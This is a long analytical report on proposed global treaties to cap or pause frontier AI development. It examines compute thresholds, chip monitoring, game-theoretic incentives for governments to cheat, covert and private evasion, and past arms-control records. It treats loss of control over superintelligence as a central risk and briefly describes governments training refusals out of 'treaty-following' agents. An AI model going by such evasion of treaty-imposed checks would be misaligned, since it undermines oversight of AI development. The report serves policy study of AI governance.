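# Whether governments would keep a global agreement to restrict AI, and how far citizens could evade it

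## What a global AI ban would forbid and who could break it

An international agreement to restrict artificial intelligence would commit governments to cap, pause or ban the development of AI more powerful than what already exists. No such agreement is in force. Several research groups have drafted one, mostly because they fear that the makers of superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, might be unable to control it. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general.) The drafts borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control, and they face the same doubts. Governments that sign might cheat, governments that stay out might keep developing more powerful AI, and companies or individuals might ignore the rules. How serious each doubt is depends on what the rules forbid and how much equipment it takes to break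 them.

Diplomacy is far behind the draft agreements. In September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), but in mid-November the planned warning mechanism was still not operational (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

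### Training, inference and chips

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine what it does with an input. Leading models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training sets these weights. A computer gives the model some text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and slightly adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. Developers then usually add post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems or carry out tasks on its own.

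Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question, without changing its weights. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, and a copy of the weights works as well as the original. Rules about training therefore can't withdraw an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to copy, run and alter. The drafts accept this limit, mostly leaving existing models alone and trying to control the making of stronger ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that this approach would no longer be enough once somebody had trained a model that can do catastrophic harm simply by running. Governments would then have to control inference as well, which would take much more invasive measures.

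Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes, though people also use the word for the chips that supply it. This calculation is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each fragment of text. Training a model with 10 billion weights on 17 trillion fragments therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP.

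Ordinary processors are far too slow for this. Developers use specialised AI chips that do thousands of multiplications at once, and the usual yardstick is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. To add up different kinds of chip, analysts convert each one's processing performance into "H100-equivalents", as AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* does throughout. The same chip can train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, so an inspector who finds a hall full of chips still doesn't know what they are being used for.

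How much training a given pile of chips can do follows from one multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

The third factor is needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run job. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second. The best-known draft would let anyone keep a cluster of at most sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility. At 40%, sixteen H100s deliver 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second. Over a year, which is about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, they produce about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. They pass 10^22 FLOP after 18 days and 10^24 after five years.

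| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Price of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 18 days | about 3 | $100,000 |
| 10^23 | 6 months | about 32 | $1 million |
| 10^24 | 5 years | about 320 | $10 million |
| 10^25 | 50 years | about 3,200 | $100 million |
| 10^26 | 500 years | about 32,000 | $1 billion |

The prices are based on roughly $500,000 for sixteen H100s, Scher and colleagues' figure for 2025, and exclude buildings, electricity and staff.

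The lower rows show why frontier training, the training of the most capable models, has needed thousands of chips. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the same draft. Training a model of that size within a few months takes thousands of chips, wired closely together because they must constantly exchange results. Such machines are hard to overlook. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI and the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, contained about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. The paper also found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months. The research firm Epoch AI counted about 20 million AI chips in the world by the summer of 2026, according to Satariano, Mozur and colleagues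 in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, which also reports a forecast of 200 million by the end of 2028.

The five-year estimate for sixteen chips may be too long, because developers can also train with less precise, 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Scher and colleagues themselves assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of peak speed when they estimate what training runs cost. On those assumptions, sixteen H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in two years and 10^22 in a week.

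### The MIRI draft

Proposals for a treaty limiting compute date back to at least 2023, when Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted one that centered on a global compute cap, a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, published a far more detailed draft by Scher and colleagues on its technical governance team. Four or five of the draft's fifteen articles contain most of the rules that someone could break.

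The training rules depend on how much compute a run uses. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the code, the data and the expected compute to an international technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors on the site must both approve the run. The technical body then monitors the run and can pause it. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. For post-training, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP, to stop anyone from making an existing model much more capable. MIRI also mentions exceptions for some specialised runs, such as narrow medical ones.

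The draft's limits are low enough to forbid retraining, from scratch, some models that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose cautious limits, arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and that setting the limit too high would be the worse mistake. They expect negotiators to debate the figures.

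Inspectors could not enforce such limits if they had to check every computer, so the draft restricts hardware. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must move into a facility that the technical body monitors. MIRI compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab and estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit equals about 50 to 160 home computers. Chip plants must also accept monitoring or shut. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's most advanced equipment comes from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Data centres must shut if inspectors cannot establish what their chips are doing.

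A lab that obeys the hardware rule could still exceed the training thresholds. With a cluster of sixteen H100s, it could cross the monitoring line in under three weeks and the post-training limit in six months, and inspectors would have no reason to visit. The hardware rule protects only the top threshold, 10^24 FLOP, by making it slow to reach. That may be enough if the danger starts there, but it is less reassuring if the danger comes from post-training a strong model that somebody has already released.

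The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let people reach the same capability with less compute. The restricted list includes ways of training across scattered computers, more efficient AI chips, and methods that would make general-purpose models much stronger or much cheaper to train. Research on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

An Executive Council oversees all this. Its only members at first are the US and China, and it decides by unanimous consent. It approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site), can veto the technical body's decisions, and rules on disputes. A party (a state that has joined) has five days to answer an inquiry. If the council confirms a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to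 build superintelligence and other means have failed, the draft lets parties go as far as targeted cyber or military attacks. A party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

The unanimity rule looks like a weak point. MIRI's summary mentions no exception for an accused council member, and without one, a ruling against the United States or China would need that country's own vote. The other country could still rely on its own intelligence service, whose independent checking the draft expressly provides for, and on the right to act on credible evidence. Between the two founders, verification (methods for checking that another party is obeying) would therefore matter more than council rulings.

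Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, and they say the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Plan A, a slowdown under inspection

A rival proposal, *AI 2040*, would slow AI down without freezing it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", published it in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". "We're not exactly de-growthers," the group's leader, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story with policy supplements, which its six writers present as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the US and China strike a deal in 2029. They delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and enter what the writers call "mutually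 assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which the targets are data centres instead of cities.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how the plan would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of newly made chips by telling the few companies that design and produce them to sell only to licensed customers. Next they track down existing chips, and the AI Futures Project estimates they could find 98.5% of them. All of these chips then go into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can monitor what the other side's machines are doing. Existing companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they pause the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans and use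 models at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' page for a long interview with Kokotajlo, describes a deal that would outlaw a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster than people can follow. Rodriguez and Cox explain in their summary of the interview that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the result, without a world regulator. They give two reasons for thinking this practical. About 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and the monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars at first and then add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

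Plan A reverses almost every choice in MIRI's draft except the one about chips. MIRI's draft sets a fixed limit on computation, whereas Plan A limits capability and raises that limit over time. Plan A would also publish the dangerous research that MIRI's draft would restrict. Both plans depend on knowing where nearly all the chips are.

Secret cheating would gain a government less under Plan A than under a freeze. Suppose a government hides 100,000 chips. Under Plan A the legal projects keep growing, so the hidden chips matter less each year, and Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Under a freeze the legal projects stop advancing, and the same chips may be enough to overtake them. Open defection, however, is a greater danger under Plan A. The world would have many more chips, already installed and powered, and a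 government that expelled the auditors could turn them to forbidden work at once. The time it would then need to reach the forbidden capability, called the breakout time, could be very short. MIRI's draft has a milder version of this problem because it also lets existing chips keep running. Scher and colleagues concede that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties scrapped the chips and the factories, but they judged that the world would not accept the cost.

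A breach would also be easier to identify under MIRI's draft, which has thresholds, deadlines and a body that rules on disputes, than under Plan A. Plan A explains at length how each side would see the other's compute, but much less about who decides what. The first objection in a critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that the deal "has no actual decision procedures". Someone would have to set a moving ceiling and someone would have to measure whether a new model exceeds it, and both governments would have a stake in the answer.

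### Three kinds of violator

A party that wants to break the agreement in secret would set up a covert project, a hidden programme that its government runs or backs. Any large state could afford the $7 billion that a machine like Colossus costs. The government can classify the work, guard the site and swear the staff to secrecy, and it controls the police and customs officers who might otherwise discover the project. Foreign inspectors can enter only on terms it has accepted. Chips are harder to get, because every chip the project uses must be missing from a count that rivals are checking. The site also needs a great deal of electricity, and the work needs specialists. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, few enough for a foreign intelligence service to notice when some of them drop out of public view. But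 a government that hid just 1.5% of today's 20 million chips would have 300,000 of them. If each were about as fast as an H100, the formula gives roughly 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, some 900 times MIRI's top threshold.

A rogue state, meaning any state that refuses to join the agreement or openly breaks it, does its forbidden work in the open. The term implies no moral judgement. A state that never joined has broken no promise, because treaties bind only their members, and it has no inspectors to deceive. But most such states would have few AI chips. The US has most of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China comes second, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If those two were enforcing the agreement, a holdout could not buy from Nvidia, TSMC or ASML. MIRI's draft also weakens a holdout's legal position by letting parties act against non-members, with force as a last resort.

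If the US or China withdrew, it would pose a much more serious problem than other rogue states. Either country would still have data centres full of working chips, engineers to run them and nuclear weapons to deter others from intervening. The twelve-month notice period would do little to restrain a government that no longer cared about the agreement.

Private evaders are companies, groups or individuals who break the rules without their government's backing. Companies own most of the world's AI supercomputers, so a large AI company already has everything a covert project would have to steal. It cannot easily hide any of it, because the locations of its data centres are known and thousands of employees know what goes on inside. A small group is easier to hide but has far less computing power. Sixteen H100 chips would fit in a spare room and perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days. They draw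 about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens, compared with 300 megawatts for the Colossus supercomputer. Such a group can stay hidden as long as it has little computing power, though it could build on strong open-weight models instead of starting from nothing.

Unlike a state, a company or small group has no sovereignty to protect it from enforcement. The first article of MIRI's draft agreement forbids parties to let anyone within their jurisdiction work towards superintelligence, so an evader's own government would have a duty to stop it and could use police, courts and prisons to do so. Evaders would still have ordinary legal protections, which vary from country to country. For example, the police may need a warrant, and a prosecutor has to prove the case.

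Some violators would fall between these kinds. A company that trains in secret with a minister's approval is part of a covert project, whoever owns the chips. A government that chooses not to investigate has broken its duty under the first article, but another party would have to show that the government knew.

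## Why a government would keep its word or cheat

A government that joined the agreement would repeatedly have to decide whether to keep obeying it. Its leaders would have to guess what their rival was doing, and the two sides might disagree about how dangerous the forbidden AI was. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, has two standard models of this situation. Which one fits depends largely on how frightened the leaders are.

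### How fear changes the game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if both had held back. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, so it cheats only if it doesn't trust the other to hold back. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together, but who may each run after a hare if they doubt the others.

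The same two countries can face either problem. Suppose that the first country to build superintelligence gains 1 and the other loses 1, and that each has an even chance of winning if both race. Suppose also that any race, by one country or by both, carries some chance that the builders lose control of the result. That would cost each country 9 and leave no winner. One country's average results then look like this:

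| Who races | If the chance of losing control is 5% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| This country alone | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| The rival alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

A leader who puts the chance of losing control at 5% faces a prisoner's dilemma and should race whatever the rival does. Racing yields +0.50 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, and −0.45 rather than −1.40 if the rival races. At 20%, racing alone is worse than holding back together, but holding back while the rival races is worse still. The best policy is then to copy the rival, which makes it a stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of losing control exceeds V/(V + X), where V is the value of the prize and X is the loss from a disaster. That threshold is 1/10 in this example, but the numbers are invented, and for a leader who valued the prize at 3 instead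 of 1 it would be 25%.

Even frightened leaders need some assurance that their rivals will hold back. At 20%, a leader should hold back if the rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. At 11%, just past the switch, the rival must be 90% likely to hold back.

For an agreement to hold, both leaders also have to fear an AI disaster. If Washington put the chance of disaster at 20% and Beijing put it at 5%, Beijing would want to cheat, and Washington, expecting that, would race too. In September 2026 President Trump was still calling the wider alarm about AI a "hoax", according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), while President Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. Their public statements don't show how likely either man thinks a disaster is.

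The AI Futures Project expects Chinese leaders to take superintelligence more seriously as the stakes become obvious. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this treats a disagreement about interests as a lack of information. He argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under an international regime that exposes their research.

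### What it takes to deter cheating

Where fear is too weak to keep a government honest, the other parties have to rely on punishment. Let G be the gain from undetected cheating, L the loss if the others find out, and p the probability that they do. On average cheating brings in

(1 − p) × G − p × L

which is negative when p > G/(G + L).

Suppose a government trains a model somewhat above the limit to give its software companies a year's advantage. Say this is worth 2 if undetected, and discovery would cost 10 in sanctions and lost trade. The government can then expect to lose by cheating if the chance of discovery exceeds 2/12, or about 17%. Even rather poor intelligence gathering might detect cheating that often.

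If the prize is instead lasting dominance over every rival, worth 200, and the penalty is still 10, the threshold becomes 200/210, or 95%. Doubling the penalty lowers it only to 91%. To lower it to 50%, the other parties would have to threaten a loss as large as the prize, and few penalties short of war would be nearly that large.

But the prize is worth 200 only to a government that is sure it can control what it builds. If losing control would cost nine times as much as dominance is worth, as in the earlier example, the expected gain shrinks as the leader's estimate of the danger rises:

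| Leader's estimate of the chance of losing control | Expected gain from cheating | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 95% |
| 5% | 100 | 91% |
| 8% | 40 | 80% |
| 9% | 20 | 67% |
| 9.5% | 10 | 50% |
| 10% or more | 0 or less | none |

A leader's fear barely reduces the need for inspection until it gets close to the switching point, where it removes nearly all of that need. Persuading him that the risk is 5% instead of zero would hardly affect how closely other governments must watch him, but raising his estimate from 8% to 10% could determine whether he cheats at all.

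Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a fuller model in which cheating takes time. In each period, a state that arms in secret has a probability λ of succeeding. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side has a probability τ of noticing. If one leaves out the cost of arming and the discounting of future gains, their condition for a deal that the arming state will not secretly break is

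[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × W

Here S is what the deal saves the two sides by preventing an arms race or a war. Part of that saving can go to the arming state as a reward for obeying. W is how much better off that state would be after arming successfully than after being punished. Suppose W is ten times S. If a covert project has a 1% chance of success each month, the other side needs a 9% chance of noticing it each month. If the project has a 5% chance, the other side needs 47%. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the faster a state can arm, the more closely the others must watch it. They show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

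Their model allows for missed violations but not for false alarms, which seem likely with AI. In the argument over the AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air. The alarm about a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree. If a government that obeys still faces a probability f of the same penalty, obeying becomes less attractive and the threshold rises to (G + fL)/(G + L). In the modest case, a 10% rate of false alarms raises it from 17% to 25%.

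### Catching a cheat in time

Detection helps only if it comes before breakout. Once the violator has the forbidden capability, the others may be unable to impose any penalty. So p must be the probability of discovery while the others still have time to act.

Suppose the other parties have a 10% chance each month of discovering a covert project. They would have a 47% chance of discovering it within six months and a 92% chance within 24, and would need 29 months to reach the 95% that the dominance case requires. They also need time to confirm the evidence, agree on a response and carry it out. If breakout takes twelve months and the response takes four, they have only eight months to discover the project, and their chance of doing so is 57%. If a project that nobody has found after a year is well hidden, its chance of discovery in the following month would be lower than 10%, and these figures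 would be too high.

*AI 2040* estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted this passage and objected that China might sign the deal just to slow the United States down, and run a covert project as well. Signing would slow the United States whether or not China cheated, so the objection explains why Beijing might sign but not why it would cheat. A bigger problem with the conclusion is that low odds alone don't make cheating a bad bet. With a prize of 200 and a penalty of 10, a 10% chance of winning adds 20 to the expected value of cheating, while a 90% chance of punishment subtracts only 9. The expected penalty would be even smaller if some failed projects were never found. Low odds will deter a government only if the penalty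 is large compared with the prize, or if its leaders fear what they would be building.

### What inspections give away

Letting inspectors in would raise the chance of detecting cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was obeying, the two sides could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, each side would learn immediately if the other cheated and could respond as it would have without a deal. It would have lost nothing by signing, and both sides would have saved the cost of arming in the meantime.

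An inspector checking a military base for forbidden weapons also learns where its buildings are, how well soldiers guard them and perhaps how to destroy them. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting problem the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the side receiving the information would rather use it to attack or arm than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, even after suspending its weapons programmes, because it feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

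The problem is worse where inspectors must visit many sites, and where those sites hold other secrets. It is milder where civilian companies own the sites and a free press has already published much of what an inspector would see. An American data centre might therefore be easier to open to inspectors than a Chinese one. Friedman argues that Plan A would require China to become as open to auditors as the United States, and the United States to direct its industry as firmly as China does.

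Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies suffer most from this trade-off. They rated each of 24 military technologies on how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use, and on how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy rely on it.

| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy and the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: the best prospects for a deal | Warships, aircraft: limits are possible, with spies or restricted inspections as the check |
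| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections because these reveal little else | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites: the "dead zone" |

In the dead zone, states need intrusive inspections to detect cheating but cannot accept them, because the inspectors would learn too much about everything else. For example, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the superpowers repeatedly failed to agree to ban anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had severe verification problems.

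Some analysts argue that military AI will look like civilian AI from the outside, and that governments will refuse to disclose algorithms that might reveal other military or commercial secrets. War on the Rocks (2026) applies the same reasoning to the United States and China. It adds that both are reluctant to accept limits because AI is progressing too quickly for them to judge how much those limits would disadvantage them later.

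This is strong evidence against a treaty on what military AI may do, but weaker evidence against one that relies on counting chips. Friedman thinks Plan A is unrealistic but accepts that large data centres, chip plants and power infrastructure are easier to observe than ordinary software development. Spies might do much of the counting, as they did for battleships between the world wars, and they would now have satellites to help. Checking compliance becomes difficult again when inspectors need to know what the chips are computing. Shutting the chips down would avoid this problem, but MIRI's draft and Plan A both let many of them keep running.

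Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could regulate how states use such technologies instead of what they possess. They admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable for cyberattacks, but a late response would not help much if an AI system's makers permanently lost control of it.

Another approach would make cheating harder without on-site inspectors. Legal scholars have proposed "treaty-following" AI agents, which would refuse instructions that break a treaty. A covert project that depended on such agents to write code and run experiments would be unable to do much of its work. But a government that holds a model's weights could try to train the refusals away, and other states would still ask for access to verify that it was using the approved agents for all its work.

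### Whether rivals would always cheat a little

Besides racing or holding back, a government could go slightly over the agreed limit. Suppose negotiators set the limit at the point where a little more capability would add as much danger as benefit for the two countries combined. A country that went slightly further would keep the benefit for itself and gain an edge over its rival, but both would share the added danger, so each has a reason to exceed the limit. If both became more frightened, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still have a reason to exceed it.

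This account of the temptation to cheat seems right, but it doesn't mean that any deal would collapse. Going slightly over the limit brings only a small gain, and a 17% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating in the modest case above. A government that wanted a decisive lead would have to go far beyond the limit, where the danger is greatest, and a system that nobody can control wouldn't benefit even the country that built it first.

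The weak point in this reply is that governments judge the danger for themselves. The government most confident in its own engineers would be the most likely to cheat, and if its project were secret, few outsiders could tell it that it had misjudged the danger. Small violations can also add up. If one country exceeds the limit by 5% and nobody reacts, its rival will probably do the same, and any further cheating would start from that level.

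### Whether both sides would want the deal

Even two frightened governments with good inspectors might fail to agree on terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a basic tension, which the economist Thomas Schelling first identified, between the benefits rivals share under an agreement and each side's wish for the best possible position. Friedman thinks Plan A fails because of this tension. It attracts China by sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, which Washington would probably not accept, but Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

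*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would feel any need for the deal. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and points out that China leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots. In a reply, one of the plan's writers at the AI Futures Project conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up, but added that the United States would then have more, since the side that is falling behind usually wants a deal most. On this view, a deal would be easiest to reach when both sides feared losing, and it would have to stay attractive after one of them no longer did.

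A harsher view is that America's rivals do not want the stability that arms control offers. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia aim to overturn the existing order, while the United States seeks stability to preserve it. His argument, which is about arms control in general, is weaker for superintelligence, because even a state that wants to overturn the existing order has no use for a machine that would also bring down that state's government. It applies better to a powerful AI that a government expects to control.

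### Elections, companies and exit clauses

A government may abandon an agreement because it changes its mind or because voters replace it. A ten-year agreement would have to survive two or three American presidential elections. Friedman lists others who could block or weaken it: Congress controls the money, courts hear claims from companies that own the data centres, individual states influence energy and construction, and the Senate must consent to a formal treaty. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can drop that more easily than a treaty.

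Companies would have strong reasons to lobby for looser limits, since a freeze would reduce the value of chips and data centres they had already paid for. The costs would fall on a few rich firms that knew what they were losing, while the benefits would be spread across everyone and hard to see. So far, the industry has not been united against restraint. In July 2026, staff from several leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. But even a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may fight a rule that idles its own machines.

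An exit clause makes it easier for a government to leave, but a government that can leave legally has less reason to cheat in secret, and an open departure warns the others. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can choose to expel the inspectors before it arms. This provokes an immediate response, but it also stops the other side from exploiting what inspectors could show it. The notice period in MIRI's draft is meant to give the remaining parties time to prepare.

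Leaving the deal may also become more tempting over time. Under Plan A, total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040 while the deal held software back, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If the deal then broke down, that hardware would be available for a much faster race than the one the deal had interrupted. G in the deterrence condition therefore keeps rising, and penalties that were adequate in the first year might not be by the tenth.

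### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

The United States had opposed global rules all year. In February, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any form of global AI governance at an international summit in India, The Brussels Times reported in *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026). Before his September summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to The Tribune.

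Other governments asked for more in "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September with the signatures of 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union. By the next day the signatories came from 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They want mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would write common standards, help countries check compliance and convene them whenever AI passed certain capability levels.

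The call is not binding and does not specify those levels (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the original list. It also does not ask for a slowdown, but it does suggest that a fair number of governments might support inspections if the two leading powers agreed to them.

In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to something narrower, a dialogue and an incident channel. Neither includes verification or enforcement, and War on the Rocks classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that before the channel can do much, both governments must require their own companies to report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National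 Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

The next talks were held alongside the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he called for care with its "bad elements".

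Some American politicians want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The China specialist Yun Sun did not expect the changes in Congress after that month's midterm elections to fundamentally alter Beijing's approach, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). She said Congress can investigate and obstruct, but the president's preferences would still carry great weight. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

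### Forecasts of a deal and its survival

Plan A's designers think it is unlikely to happen, with individual estimates ranging from 3% to 15%, according to both Friedman and the Japanese site Timewell. Timewell adds that they consider an all-out race the most likely path, at 25% to 50%.

Friedman also cites an estimate from their analysis that the agreement, once made, would have a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply a 2% to 8% chance that Plan A comes about and then lasts ten years without serious impairment. The figures are judgements, because there is no record of similar agreements from which to calculate them.

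A 48% chance of failure over ten years works out to about 6% a year. If that risk stayed constant, the agreement would have a 27% chance of lasting twenty years and a 14% chance of lasting thirty. MIRI's draft, which might have to last that long, is a different agreement and could prove more or less durable.

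## How earlier bans on dangerous technology were kept and broken

No past agreement is similar enough to a freeze on AI to show how often one would fail. But governments have been agreeing to limit or ban dangerous technologies for about a century, and they have mostly kept those agreements. A few cheated on a huge scale, and some of them got away with it for more than ten years.

### Whether treaties change behaviour

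*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled the existing statistical research on treaties' effects. One of the team told Nautilus that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. About 82 of these had enough detail to combine, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance did what their drafters intended. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction.

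Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, according to Poirier and Hoffman in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

These findings seem to count against an AI agreement, which would be a security treaty and would rely heavily on oversight, but they have limits. The team counted only treaties among more than two countries, which leaves out the nuclear deals between Washington and Moscow, the closest precedent for one between Washington and Beijing. Poirier and Hoffman also accept that some treaties may show no effect because few people have studied them rigorously. And oversight of a human rights treaty often means reading governments' reports on themselves, which is very different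 from counting missiles.

High rates of compliance can make treaties look more effective than they are. In the early 1990s, some scholars noticed that governments usually obey treaties even though they rarely face punishment, and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that governments choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes, since an orchestra that has stopped rehearsing can still play cleanly if it switches to easier pieces.

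One measure of a treaty's "depth" is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one example, two countries with 100% tariffs agree to cut them, and each can punish the other's cheating by raising tariffs again. A 5% cut holds if the punishment lasts two periods, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Cold War arms control fits this account fairly well. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. The second would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Later treaties made large cuts, but the Soviet system was changing or collapsing by then, and nobody knows how many weapons Moscow would have kept without the treaties.

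The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the major navies' warships. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made, and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser and an Italian one were each 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to the ones it knew about.

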